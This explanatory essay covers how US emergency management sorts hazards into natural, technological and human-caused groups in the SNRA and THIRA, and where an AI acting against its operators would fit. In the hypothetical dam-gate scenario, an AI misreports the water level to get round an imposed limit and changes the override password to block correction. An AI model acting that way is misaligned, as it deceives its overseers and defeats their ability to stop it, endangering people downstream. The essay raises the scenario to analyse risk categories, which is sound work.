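# Natural, technological and human-caused hazards in US risk assessment, and where a goal-directed AI system would fit

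## How US emergency management decides what to prepare for

Emergency management means preparing for disasters, limiting their damage, responding to them and recovering from them. In the United States, cities and counties carry out most of this work, the states manage it, and the federal government, chiefly through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), supports them when an event is too big for them to handle. No government has the money to prepare for everything, so officials list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, and use those estimates to set priorities.

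Hazard lists in US emergency management usually have three categories. Natural hazards, such as hurricanes, arise from weather, geology or disease. Technological hazards are accidents or failures of systems and structures, such as a dam collapse. Human-caused hazards are harms that a person or group inflicts on purpose, such as a bombing.

US emergency management classifies hazards as natural, technological or human-caused according to what causes the event, regardless of the damage. For example, a town below a dam could flood because a hurricane overfills the reservoir, because old concrete cracks, or because someone sets off explosives at the dam. The same streets would flood in each case, but the first hazard is natural, the second technological and the third human-caused. Officials were using these groups years before anyone had to ask where a misbehaving AI system would fit.

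### Hazard, threat and risk

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, published a second edition of its *Risk Lexicon* in September 2010, partly because its branches had been using the same words in different ways. The lexicon defines a hazard as a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty" (DHS, 2010), which covers both earthquakes and poorly maintained storage tanks.

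The DHS definition of "threat" is about as broad as its definition of "hazard", covering any natural or man-made occurrence, person or action with the potential to do harm. But a note in the entry for "hazard" distinguishes a threat as having a target, so a bomber would be a threat and a flood would be a hazard. People in homeland security often use "threat" this way, to imply that someone means harm, though plenty of official documents use it for anything dangerous, including pandemics. The narrower sense is more useful because "hazard" doesn't indicate whether anyone intends harm.

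Risk combines the likelihood of an unwanted event with its consequences. A flood that comes once in ten years and does $50 million of damage costs an average of $5 million a year. A dam collapse that engineers expect once in 200 years, with $1 billion of damage, has the same average annual cost. By this measure the two risks are equal, although a mayor might well fear the dam collapse more.

That arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. DHS illustrated it with an imaginary facility that has a 20% chance of suffering a natural disaster. The facility also faces a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10% chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails too. Multiplying the last three figures gives a 0.15% chance of a successful attack. The chance of damage from either source is then about 20.1%, only about 0.1 percentage points more than from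 a natural disaster alone.

The hard part is finding the inputs. Analysts can estimate the chance of a storm from records of past storms. The chance of an attempted attack depends on what the attacker wants and is able to do, and it can change once the attacker sees the guards. An adaptive hazard is one whose behaviour changes in response to the defences against it. In its lexicon, DHS applied "adaptive risk" only to threats that people cause intentionally, and classed natural and technological hazards as non-adaptive. This division was sensible in 2010, because hazards such as tornadoes and leaking tanks do not respond to the defences against them.

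### One agency for every kind of disaster

The federal government gave disaster relief case by case from the early 1800s until 1950, when Congress passed a general law, the Disaster Relief Act. Even then, no single office coordinated relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the states found the scattered responsibilities a problem, and in 1977 the National Governors' Association urged the president to bring responsibility for both natural and man-made disasters into a single office. President Jimmy Carter drew up a reorganisation plan, Congress approved it, and FEMA came into being on 1 April 1979.

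In July 1979, President Carter by executive order made the new agency, FEMA, responsible for both coordinating the management of peacetime emergencies and civil defence, which means protecting civilians in case of enemy attack. The two jobs had developed separately. The Congressional Research Service dates FEMA's adoption of the all-hazards approach to this order. Under that approach, the agency builds capabilities it can use in many kinds of emergency instead of writing a separate plan for every cause. For example, a broadcast warning can tell people to leave ahead of a flood or a missile, and FEMA took over functions connected with the Emergency Broadcast System that same year.

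Planning for "all hazards" means considering every hazard, "whether natural, technological, or human caused", according to FEMA's *Principles of Emergency Management Supplement* (2007). The working group behind it, made up of practitioners and academics convened by FEMA's training institute that year, warned that planners who treat all hazards the same will fail. The group reasoned that people react to all disasters in some of the same ways, and that these common actions form the basis of most emergency plans. It described the general plan as "based on the consequences of the event, not the promulgating action". But the group also held that disasters differ in ways that call for their own plans, and that only a risk assessment will show which differences matter in a given place.

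So the general plan leaves out the cause of a disaster, and the special plans cover it. A shelter manager hardly needs to know why a dam broke, but the people trying to prevent the next dam failure do.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 shifted the system's focus towards terrorism. Congress created DHS the following year, and FEMA, until then an independent agency, became part of it in March 2003. In December 2003, President George W. Bush issued HSPD-8, a directive on national preparedness. After Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, Congress passed a reform law in 2006 that required every state to report each year on how ready it was.

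### PPD-8 and the two risk assessments

On 30 March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced the Bush directive with Presidential Policy Directive 8, or PPD-8. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* describes PPD-8 as an evolution of the Bush directive. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* (2011) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to produce a National Preparedness Goal. The Goal was to identify the "core capabilities", such as search and rescue, that the country needs for the types of incident posing the greatest risk to its security. Secretary Janet Napolitano signed the first edition on 23 September 2011, two days before the deadline given in DHS's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD/8* (2012).

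PPD-8 also defines preparedness as the planning, organising, equipping, training and exercising that build and maintain the country's capabilities to prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from the gravest threats. The White House endorsed the all-hazards approach by name and structured it much as the 2007 working group had, with basic plans for all hazards and annexes for the special requirements of particular threats.

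The directive names four examples of the greatest risks: terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters. The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude accidents, but their omission suggests that the focus was elsewhere. The directive backs all-hazards planning, yet one of its five kinds of capability depends on who or what is causing the harm. The White House defined "prevention" as stopping acts of terrorism only, while protection and mitigation extend to other disasters.

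The Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA) was meant to identify the greatest national risks, on which the Goal is based. The Secretary of Homeland Security led it in 2011, with help from the offices of the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. DHS's public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), says that federal officials used the findings to choose the Goal's core capabilities and set targets for them. Most of the results remain secret. The assessment covers "national-level events", which are types of incident that could test the whole country's preparedness. Its participants sorted these events into the three groups under slightly longer names: natural, technological/accidental (the "accident group" for short) and adversarial/human-caused (the "adversarial group"). DHS later revised the work, and the *2015 Strategic National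 Risk Assessment* (2015) has the same purpose of giving a strategic view of the risks facing the nation.

The groups are less distinct in practice, because a hazard in one group can cause hazards in another. FEMA's training page *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)* gives the example of a hurricane that leads to flooding, dam failures and a spill of hazardous materials. The dam failures and the spill are technological hazards that follow from a natural one.

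States and communities have their own process, the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). It is used by the states, territories, urban areas and Tribes that receive preparedness grants from DHS, and FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 256 expected respondents. They use THIRA to decide how much capability they need, then measure what they have against that target in a companion review. Both FEMA and the jurisdictions use the results to set priorities for their programmes. The four-step method in FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* covers natural, technological and human-caused threats and hazards, the same three categories used at the national level. DHS also intended that communities could start from the national assessment's list of events and add to it.

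The federal government has been retreating from its broad all-hazards role since 2025. FEMA still proposed in February 2026 to keep collecting the THIRA reports without change. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that FEMA's administrator redefined emergency management in September 2026 as "the strategic coordination of emergency services".

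### An AI system acting against its operators

An AI system is goal-directed if it selects actions because they advance some objective, and tries other routes when one is blocked. A thermostat also has a target, in a sense, but it can only signal the boiler, and it will keep signalling even if the wire between them is cut. In the same situation, a capable AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, may look for another way to warm the house. The term "goal-directed" describes a pattern of behaviour that an observer can check, and implies nothing about consciousness.

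The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is entitled to direct it. Loss of control means that the system acts against the operator's wishes and the operator cannot promptly correct or stop it. Two more familiar problems can look much like loss of control from outside, and the example of an imaginary dam with computer-controlled gates helps distinguish them.

Suppose first that the control program mixes up feet and metres. It reads a full reservoir as a low one and keeps the gates shut, so water pours over the top. This is an ordinary software fault. The program was only following a bad instruction, and an engineer can fix the problem by correcting that line.

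Suppose the program is sound, but a man with a grudge against the water company uses an AI system to break into the controls and open the gates. This is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. He is the one who intended the flood. Police can look for him, and a court can punish him.

For loss of control, suppose the company has put an AI system in charge of the gates and told it to earn as much as possible from hydroelectric power. A fuller reservoir earns more, so the system keeps the water high. The engineers get nervous and set a limit on the water level. The system then recalibrates the water gauge so that the reported level stays under the limit while the real level keeps rising. When the engineers notice and try to use the manual override, they find that the system has changed the password because each override reduced revenue. Nobody at the company wanted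 this, and no outsider broke in.

A fair way to tell these cases apart is to look at what happens when the harmful action is blocked. The program with the mixed-up units does not try another way to flood the valley. The man with the grudge may, but the AI system he used serves his purpose, and it loses that purpose if he is removed. The goal-directed AI system itself searches for another way, and it can keep searching even if no human wants the result.

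Real cases may be less clear-cut than these. The revenue-seeking system went wrong partly because people carelessly chose its objective, and carelessness often contributes to accidents. Someone could also deliberately release such a system knowing what it would do, which would involve both misuse and loss of control.

Much of emergency management would be the same however the event was labeled. The families in the valley need boats, beds and clean water whatever the cause, and the all-hazards approach is meant to provide these. The label matters when officials try to estimate how likely such an event is, stop one in progress, or decide which agency leads and which law applies.

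The existing definitions support two ways of classifying this case. DHS defined an accidental hazard as one that comes from negligence, error or unintended failure, which reasonably describes how the company came to have such a system at its dam. An intentional hazard comes from a deliberate action or a planned course of action, which reasonably describes what the system did to the gauge. But the same lexicon defines an "adversary" as an individual, a group, an organisation or a government, and the system is none of these. The three hazard groups sort events by cause, and the cause here is something people made that acts as if it had aims. It is unclear whether it belongs with technological hazards such as the cracked dam, with human-caused hazards such as the bomber, or in a separate group.

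## The three groups in the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment

The 2011 SNRA covers 23 national-level events, which DHS listed in its public summary that December. Nine are natural, four are accidents and ten are attacks. The right-hand column below shows how large or specific an event must be to count.

| Group | Event | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Animal disease | Unintentional introduction of foot-and-mouth disease into US livestock |
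| Natural | Earthquake | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Natural | Flood | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Natural | Human pandemic | Severe influenza that makes a quarter of the population ill |
| Natural | Hurricane | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Natural | Space weather | Solar bursts that cause outages and damage |
| Natural | Tsunami | A wave of about 50 feet on the Pacific coast |
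| Natural | Volcanic eruption | An eruption in the Pacific Northwest |
| Natural | Wildfire | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Accidental | Biological food contamination | At least 100 people in hospital and a response in several states |
| Accidental | Chemical spill or release | A death off site, or a death anywhere plus evacuation or sheltering off site |
| Accidental | Dam failure | At least one death |
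| Accidental | Radiological release | Reactor core damage that releases radiation |
| Adversarial | Aircraft as a weapon | No minimum |
| Adversarial | Armed assault | At least one death or injury |
| Adversarial | Biological attack (not on food) | No minimum |
| Adversarial | Chemical or biological attack on food | No minimum |
| Adversarial | Chemical attack (not on food) | No minimum |
| Adversarial | Cyber attack on data | At least $1 billion in losses |
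| Adversarial | Cyber attack on physical infrastructure | At least one death or $100 million in losses |
| Adversarial | Explosives attack | At least one death or injury |
| Adversarial | Nuclear attack | Detonation in a major population centre |
| Adversarial | Radiological attack | No minimum |

### Thresholds and entry rules

DHS set each threshold using expert advice and the data it had. Some thresholds are in dollars and others in casualties, and one kind cannot be converted into the other because DHS never put a dollar value on a life.

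Oddly, this means that whether a flood in a town below a dam counts as a national-level event can depend on its cause. If a storm floods the town, kills three people and does $60 million of damage, the flood is too small to count. If the dam's old concrete gives way and the water causes the same deaths and damage, the dam failure does count, because one death is enough. Bombing the dam would count as an explosives attack, and hacking it to open the gates would count as a cyber attack on infrastructure.

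Six of the ten attacks have no minimum because DHS wanted to include events that could alarm the whole country even if they killed few people or cost little. The usual example is a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, which might frighten millions of people without killing anyone.

The wording of the entries also differs from group to group. All four accident entries begin with "accidental conditions". Eight of the ten attack entries name a "hostile non-state actor", which in practice means a terrorist, while the two cyber entries don't specify the attacker. Most of the natural entries don't specify how the event began, so a wildfire started by a dropped cigarette counts as a natural hazard if it does enough damage, just like one started by lightning.

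DHS also required each event to have a distinct beginning and end, and an explicit link to homeland security missions. The first requirement excluded drug trafficking and illegal immigration, which are the department's business but are ongoing. DHS left out cancer and car accidents, which account for a large share of the risk to an average American, because it considered them chronic problems that have little to do with national preparedness. It also left out slow trends such as population change.

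These rules make sense for an agency that has to plan shelters and rescue teams, but they fit badly where harm builds up slowly or nobody can tell when it started. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011 Unclassified Documentation of Findings* (2015), a public adaptation of the secret technical report, describes cyber events as the hardest to fit into the framework because cyber risk is mostly a persistent threat. Unlike a hurricane, an intruder can stay in a computer network for years.

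DHS did not present the 23 events as a complete list. The participants named three more that might be added later: failure of the electric grid, failure of a transportation system and an outbreak of plant disease.

### How the analysts estimated risk

The analysts measured each risk as an expected loss per year, which is frequency multiplied by harm.

*Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* (2015) estimates that floods above the $100 million threshold happen between once every two years and ten times a year, with a best estimate of four times a year. Past floods of that size did $740 million of direct damage on average, so the best estimate implies about $3 billion of damage a year. The low frequency gives $370 million a year and the high one gives $7.4 billion, a 20-fold range that doesn't account for some floods being worse than others.

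Because the ranges were so wide, the analysts compared events only to within a factor of ten. Hazards that cost $2 billion and $5 billion a year would be about equal on this scale, but one that cost $200 billion a year would clearly be worse.

To estimate how often natural hazards and accidents occur, the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment relied heavily on the historical record. It used the year with the most events for the upper bound and the longest gap between events for the lower bound. For attacks, it relied mainly on the judgement of experts, many of them from intelligence agencies, and counted only successful attacks, not plots that police broke up.

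The analysts assessed six kinds of harm separately: deaths; injuries and illnesses; direct economic losses; displacement; psychological distress; and environmental damage. The US National Research Council had advised against combining them into a single score. The SNRA therefore has no overall ranking, and officials have to decide for themselves how to weigh lost homes against deaths, for example.

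Some of the measures are crude. Displacement is the number of people forced from home for two days or more, so someone who is away for two days counts the same as someone who never returns. The economic figures omit indirect losses, such as those of a closed factory's suppliers, although the analysts noted that these are often larger than the direct losses. A group of experts from the Environmental Protection Agency rated environmental damage at one of four levels, from minimal to high.

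For psychological distress the analysts used a formula:

people distressed = familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × people displaced)

A disaster that kills 10 people, injures 100 and displaces 1,000 gives 50 + 100 + 500, or 650 people in serious distress. The formula multiplies this by a familiarity factor, which runs from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for events that people dread or do not understand, so the total could rise to 845. The type of event can therefore directly add no more than 30% to the estimate. The experts behind the formula had concluded that a disaster's scope and severity affect people's distress more than its type does. They also urged caution in using the measure because nobody had tried such a comparison before.

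By the analysts' best estimate, pandemic influenza was deadlier than all the other natural hazards and accidents they measured combined. They expected a pandemic like the one they modelled every 10 to 60 years, with hundreds of thousands of deaths each time. Hurricanes had the highest direct economic cost. Among the accidents, chemical releases stood out for environmental risk, alongside floods and hurricanes, because such releases happen more than once a year.

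The public cannot compare the expected losses from attacks with those from other hazards, because every frequency estimate for an attack is classified and expected loss cannot be calculated without one. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011 Unclassified Documentation of Findings* describes this comparison as a central goal of the project, and it is the main omission from the public version.

### What the estimates miss

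DHS warned that estimates based on past events may not capture rare but very severe ones, especially for accidents. For example, models of a large chlorine leak in a crowded city predict thousands or even hundreds of thousands of casualties, and the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. But the analysts found no national study of how likely such a disaster was at a US chemical plant or storage site, so they used data on US accidents from 1994 to 2010, which were more frequent and much less harmful.

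The analysts used a different method for nuclear reactors. They took their figures from power plants' licence renewal applications, some of which estimate how often fires, earthquakes or floods would damage the core. Engineers can estimate the frequency of an accident that has no historical record if they have studied the system closely enough, as they have with reactors. The SNRA's usual method has little data to draw on for a new kind of accident that nobody has studied in this way.

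The SNRA does not model how terrorists change their tactics when defences change. This is its main weakness on the adversarial side, and DHS listed it among the assessment's limits. The analysts also called all their findings provisional, because the methods and data had not yet gone through formal review.

### The same harm as accident and as attack

Three kinds of harm appear in the table twice, once as an accident and once as an attack. The clearest example is food contamination, which counts as an accident only if it puts at least 100 people in hospital and requires a response in several states, but has no minimum if it is deliberate.

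In 1984, for example, members of a religious commune in Oregon, the Rajneeshees, put Salmonella bacteria on salad bars at eight restaurants in one county. They were testing a plan to keep voters at home on election day so that their own candidates would win control of the county. The bacteria made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital. Investigators did not recognise the outbreak as deliberate until a year later, when the commune collapsed and they found its secret laboratory.

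Under the SNRA's rules, the outbreak would have been too small to count for that whole year, because it put fewer than 100 people in hospital and affected only one state. Once investigators learned that it was deliberate, it could have become a national-level event, even though nobody else had fallen ill. The analysts recognised that an attack on food may look exactly like an accident at first, but the SNRA has no category for events whose cause is still unknown.

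A chemical accident and a chemical attack can involve the same tank. If a valve corrodes and chlorine escapes, the release is an accident. If someone opens the valve on purpose, the release belongs in the adversarial group, because the analysts' list of ways to carry out a chemical attack includes sabotage of industrial facilities. Although the gas cloud would be identical, the analysts estimated accidents from federal accident databases and attacks from a classified model of terrorism.

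The radiological entries match less well. The accident entry covers only damage to a reactor core, while the attack entry covers dirty bombs and radioactive sources hidden in public places. Most radiological weapons would contaminate an area ranging from less than a city block to several square miles, and the ordinary explosive in a dirty bomb would probably cause most of the injuries. The analysts knew that a lost radioactive source could also expose people by accident, but they left that case out to concentrate on power plants.

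The analysts also wanted to include deliberate attacks on agriculture, which would have formed a fourth pair with the unintentional spread of animal disease, but they could not make the data comparable in time.

The analysts sometimes used an accident to estimate the effects of an attack. Their best estimate of how many people would leave home if hackers cut off the electricity was 400, a figure from the evacuation of a US military base after an accidental power cut. This seems reasonable, since people leave a dark, overheated building for the same reasons no matter who caused the outage.

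### Where the analysts put diseases

The disease entries are harder to explain. The natural group includes pandemic influenza, as most people would expect, but it also includes foot-and-mouth disease, even though that entry describes an "unintentional introduction" of the virus into a country that is free of it. The analysts modelled a single infected dairy herd in California. Someone could carelessly bring the virus there, for example on contaminated boots or in illegally imported meat.

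The assessment classes foot-and-mouth disease as natural and salmonella in the food supply as accidental, although in both cases a germ gets somewhere it should not be without anyone intending it. Perhaps the analysts thought of foot-and-mouth as a disease that spreads by itself once it arrives, and of food poisoning as a failure in a factory or kitchen. That would be a sensible distinction, but it does not appear in the event list.

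The 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment sorts events into three groups but discusses them under five headings, with diseases separate from natural hazards and cyber events separate from other attacks. The three groups worked well enough for sorting a list, but the analysts evidently found them less useful for explaining how each hazard behaves.

### The gap in the cyber entries

Both cyber entries are in the adversarial group. *Cyber Event affecting Data (Data as Target)* (2015), the background sheet for the first, limits the entry to attacks "intentionally caused by any type of human actor", including hackers, activists, states, terrorists, criminals and malicious insiders. The analysts did not consider unintentional breaches, accidents, equipment malfunctions or natural disasters. They used the same wording for the second entry, cyber attacks on physical infrastructure.

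In 2013 the project staff changed "attack" to "event" in the titles of the two cyber entries in response to stakeholders' concerns. The scope still covered only deliberate acts by people, so a "cyber event affecting data" did not include a software failure, though the title could suggest that it did.

The accident group does not make up for this, because none of its four entries is about software. A software fault could still count if it led to one of the listed accidents, such as a dam failure caused by a control program that confused feet with metres. But there is no entry for a fault that wipes out financial records or shuts down the power supply.

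The analysts knew that such faults could be serious. When they asked intelligence experts in the summer of 2011 how often major cyber attacks would happen, they used accidents to illustrate the possible damage. One was the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading erased about $1 trillion of stock market value within minutes before prices recovered. Another was the blackout of August 2003, when an alarm system failed at an Ohio electric utility and its operators missed problems on the grid that spread to 265 power plants in eight states and a Canadian province. A third was the Taum Sauk dam in Missouri, which released a billion gallons of water in 2005. The dam's operator said that the gauges at the dam may have shown different readings from those at the remote monitoring station.

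The analysts used accidental failures to illustrate what an attack could do, but did not assess those failures as risks in their own right. The classified version probably does not assess them either, because the project's whole analysis of cyber events is public except for the frequency estimates, and the experts who supplied those estimates worked within the same narrow scope.

The analysts had practical reasons to keep the entries narrow. They had only a few months, cyber security was a young field, and private companies were often unwilling to say what a serious incident would cost them. Even for deliberate attacks, the experts never agreed on figures for deaths or economic losses, so the main comparison could not include either cyber entry. Adding accidents would have made the work harder. But without them, destructive software behaviour that no person intended has no clear place in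 either group.

### What changed in 2015

FEMA took over the project in 2014, and a revised assessment followed in May 2015. It has 38 entries, against 23 in 2011.

| Group | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9 | 16 |
| Accidental | 4 | 10 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 10 |
| Cross-cutting | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 38 |

The participants had enough data to compare only 24 of these events numerically, and they described the other 14 in words. The detailed background sheets were still marked as a working draft that July.

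The accident group grew the most in proportion to its size. It gained oil spills, pipeline failures, industrial fires and explosions, and rail accidents with flammable cargo. It also gained "transportation system failure", which covered only bridge collapses because the team had no unclassified data on other parts of the system. The group still had no entry for software failure.

The list of natural hazards grew to include droughts, winter storms, tornadoes, heat waves and several kinds of disease. The participants set the threshold for droughts and winter storms at $1 billion, because ones that cost hundreds of millions of dollars happen several times in a normal year. They also made an exception to the rule requiring a distinct beginning and end to consider climate change.

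The new cross-cutting category contains failures of the electric grid and large urban fires. These disasters can happen on their own or result from other events on the list. If hurricanes and blackouts both had ordinary entries, the losses from a blackout caused by a hurricane would be counted twice, and the method depends on counting each loss once. The analysts dealt with a similar problem in 2011 by removing hurricanes from their flood data, and in 2015 they put the overlapping events in a separate table.

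The grid entry covers both natural and accidental causes, so it does not belong to a single group. Deliberate physical attacks on the grid are listed separately, with the other attacks. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 SNRA Working Papers* (2015) analyses 612 power failures that utilities reported between 2005 and 2014, divided among 16 causes. Storms account for many of them, and 100 are classed as "electrical system failures". Software is not one of the 16 causes, so any failures that began with a bug must be counted under broader causes. Even so, the grid entry shows that federal planners were willing to create a new category when an event did not fit the old ones.

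They treated cyber events differently. They merged the two cyber entries into one, called it an "attack" again, dropped the dollar thresholds and moved it to the list of events described only in words, but kept it in the adversarial group. A supporting study by DHS's Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis summarised 17 cyber scenarios, all involving deliberate acts, including theft of customer data, sabotage of drinking water and a coordinated attack on the grid.

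The definitions of some other attacks narrowed, so armed assaults and the use of aircraft as weapons counted only if the US government characterised them as terrorism. Whether a shooting was a national-level event could therefore depend on the gunman's motive and what officials said about it.

A surge of migrants across a land or sea border was an odd addition to the accident group, because migrants cross on purpose and no technology has to fail. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* explains in a footnote that a migrant surge is one of a class of "human-caused unintentional events", which the participants labeled "technological/accidental" to stay consistent with 2011. By that explanation, an event can belong in the accident group without a technological failure, as long as people cause it unintentionally.

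## How states and communities use the three groups in THIRA

The SNRA gave federal officials one list of hazards for the whole country, but no state faces all of them; Kansas, for example, doesn't need a plan for tsunamis. States and communities draw up their own lists through THIRA, following FEMA's Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201. FEMA published the guide in 2012 and revised it in 2013 and 2018. FEMA's web page on the process, *National Risk and Capability Assessment*, still lists the 2018 edition as current, and New Mexico's emergency management department refers grant applicants to it (New Mexico DHSEM, 2026).

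The guide uses the same three groups as the SNRA and defines human-caused incidents as the intentional actions of an adversary. Its examples of technological hazards include dam failures, train derailments, releases of hazardous materials and disruptions to utilities such as electricity. Its human-caused examples include armed assaults, biological attacks and cyber attacks.

"Human-caused" is a misleading name for that last group. If a tired worker leaves a valve open and chlorine escapes, a human caused the leak, but FEMA classifies it as a technological hazard because the worker wasn't an adversary.

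The method had five steps in the 2012 edition, four in 2013 and three in 2018. The web page for the State of Connecticut's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Guide*, last updated in April 2020, still describes five steps.

FEMA's more important change in 2018 was to standardise the wording of targets. Communities had written their own, which made it hard to compare one state with another. Now they fill in the same sentences with their own numbers. FEMA also uses this wording for a national THIRA, which covers the most catastrophic threats and hazards facing the country.

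### From a hazard to a target

FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, an online course page, lists THIRA's three current steps: identify the threats and hazards of concern, give them context, and establish capability targets.

In the first step of THIRA, planners in a county with an old dam would put dam failure on their list of hazards. In the second, they would describe a particular failure, say at three in the morning in April with the reservoir full, and estimate its effects in standard measures, such as the number of people who would need rescue, shelter or medical care. In the third, they would decide what the county should be able to do about it. FEMA provides a sentence for each target with blanks for the numbers, so the county might commit to rescuing 300 people within 12 hours.

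For each target, planners look for the threat or hazard that would be most challenging, rather than adding up the effects of every hazard on the list. If the dam failure would leave 300 people in need of rescue and a hurricane would leave 1,200, they plan the county's rescue teams around the hurricane.

Officials measure any shortfall in a companion self-assessment, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review. If the county could rescue only 700 of the 1,200 people in time, it has a gap of 500. Its officials report whether the gap comes from a lack of planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercises, and how they intend to close it. They also report what capability they have gained, kept or lost over the past year.

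The three groups are most useful in the first step, where they help planners consider hazards other than weather. Planners still need to know the cause of an event to describe it in the second step. By the third step, they are mostly working with numbers of people, buildings and miles of road, and these measures aren't specific to any group.

FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* lists 39 standard targets for states, territories and urban areas. Of these, 24 cover public warning, coordination, response and recovery, and none of them depends on whether someone caused the incident on purpose. Intent matters only in some of the prevention and protection targets. FEMA added the standard targets for prevention, protection and mitigation in 2019, a year after the third edition came out.

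### The same power failure entered twice

Suppose a region's planners enter a three-day January power outage in their THIRA twice. They list it once as a technological hazard, in which ageing equipment fails at a substation, and once as a human-caused hazard, in which hackers open the circuit breakers. In both scenarios, 200,000 customers lose power and 40,000 lose water because the pumps stop. About 5,000 people need shelter, 300 need medical care and 1,500 businesses close.

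The planners might set the following targets. The types of target are FEMA's and the numbers are invented.

| Target | Equipment failure | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restore power | 200,000 customers within 3 days | Same |
| Restore water | 40,000 customers within 2 days | Same |
| Provide shelter | 5,000 people within 12 hours, for 3 days | Same |
| Provide medical care | 300 people within 24 hours | Same |
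| Reopen businesses | 1,500 within a week | Same |
| Share intelligence | Nothing to add | 12 agencies within 4 hours of a credible threat |
| Help to stop suspects | Nothing to add | 10 staff assigned within 2 hours of a credible threat |
| Investigate and identify the attacker | Nothing to add | 8 staff assigned within 2 hours, if officials suspect terrorism |

If the region has 3,500 shelter beds, it is 1,500 short in both versions.

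In practice, restoration could take longer after a cyber attack, because engineers may have to make sure the intruder is out of the network before they reconnect anything. That could easily add a day. But planners would change the restoration target because the repair takes longer, and a complicated equipment failure could delay restoration just as much.

A state doesn't fully control whether it meets the power target. Under FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), the federal plan for outages of more than 72 hours, utility companies stay in charge of restoring electricity. The Department of Energy coordinates any federal help with repairs, while FEMA coordinates the work of keeping people alive in the meantime. The annex lists four signs that a state may need to ask for federal help, such as millions of people without power across several states. All four describe the effects of the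 outage, so either an equipment failure or an attack could meet them.

The label makes a difference in the last three rows of the table. For the intelligence target, officials review how well they collect and analyse information, and work out how quickly they could pass it on after learning of a credible threat. For the target on stopping suspects, they count the staff who could help. For the forensics target, they contact the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Force and the local "fusion center", an office where different levels of government share intelligence, and assign people to help gather evidence and identify the perpetrators.

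The forensics target applies to suspected terrorist attacks, so it doesn't match the human-caused group exactly. A criminal gang that cut the power to demand a ransom would fall into the group, but officials might not regard the gang as terrorists. However, the target requires only suspicion, so officials can begin investigating an unexplained power outage without first deciding which group it belongs in. This improves on the SNRA, which has no category for events whose cause is unknown.

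FEMA tracked these targets, which depend most on the cause of an event, less closely than the others. In 2019 the forensics target was optional. Communities had to set targets for sharing intelligence and stopping suspects, but FEMA didn't require figures on how much of those capabilities they had gained or lost during the year. It did require such figures for 22 of the response, recovery and cross-cutting targets, including shelter and power restoration. Communities still had to describe their gaps in all 32 core capabilities, including forensics.

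Hurricane Sandy cut off electricity to more than 8.5 million customers in 2012, and it took up to two weeks to restore power to 99% of them. Under the rule about the most challenging hazard, a state on the Atlantic coast would probably base its power and shelter targets on a storm like that. A three-day equipment failure would then add nothing, and planners could leave it out. They would have a reason to keep the cyber attack, even if it caused an identical outage, because investigators would have to look for whoever was responsible, which a hurricane would not require.

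### Which hazards get listed

FEMA uses two criteria to keep the list manageable. In the 2013 edition of the guide, it told communities to include threats and hazards that could plausibly occur and would significantly affect them. FEMA's 2019 target for identifying hazards has similar criteria, covering those that "are realistic and would significantly impact your communities". A tsunami in Kansas fails the first criterion, and a burst water main that closes one street for an afternoon fails the second.

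Neither test requires a calculated probability. This makes it easier to include new kinds of hazard in a THIRA than in the SNRA, whose analysts had to estimate how often an event would happen before they could compare it with the others. A county could list something that has never happened anywhere if its planners agreed that it was realistic and would do serious harm.

In practice, planners tend to rely on the past. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), a review of THIRA that FEMA commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found that THIRA was not designed to anticipate events unlike those in the historical record. Neither was the separate risk assessment that communities carry out for their hazard mitigation plans, which aim to reduce damage before a disaster happens. Fewer than half of the mitigation assessments examined in the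 review addressed future or emerging hazards.

Barnosky and colleagues were thinking mainly of natural hazards, which they expect to become more intense and less predictable. Planners can at least use climate projections to anticipate the weather, but nothing comparable exists for an AI system that acts against its operators. A county would have to read about the idea and debate whether it was realistic, and different counties could reasonably reach different answers.

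The significance test is easier to apply to something unprecedented, because its effects can resemble those of past events. If an AI system shut down the region's electricity, planners could use earlier blackouts to estimate how many people would need shelter. The blackout of August 2003 cut power to over 50 million people, some for four days, and estimates based on it don't depend on what caused it.

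But familiar effects also make the new hazard easy to leave out. If a hurricane already determines how many shelter beds the state needs, a smaller outage caused by an AI system doesn't change that number. The AI hazard would belong on the list only if it required a capability that no other hazard did. That might be the ability to shut down a system that keeps finding ways to stay on. None of the 39 standard targets covers this. The cybersecurity target comes closest, but it measures only how often officials review the cyber incident plans for critical facilities and how many facilities the reviews cover, so a state could meet it without knowing how to stop such a system.

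So if a state's THIRA omits AI, its planners might still have considered the risk and found that, by FEMA's measures, it didn't change what they needed.

### One hazard, several headings

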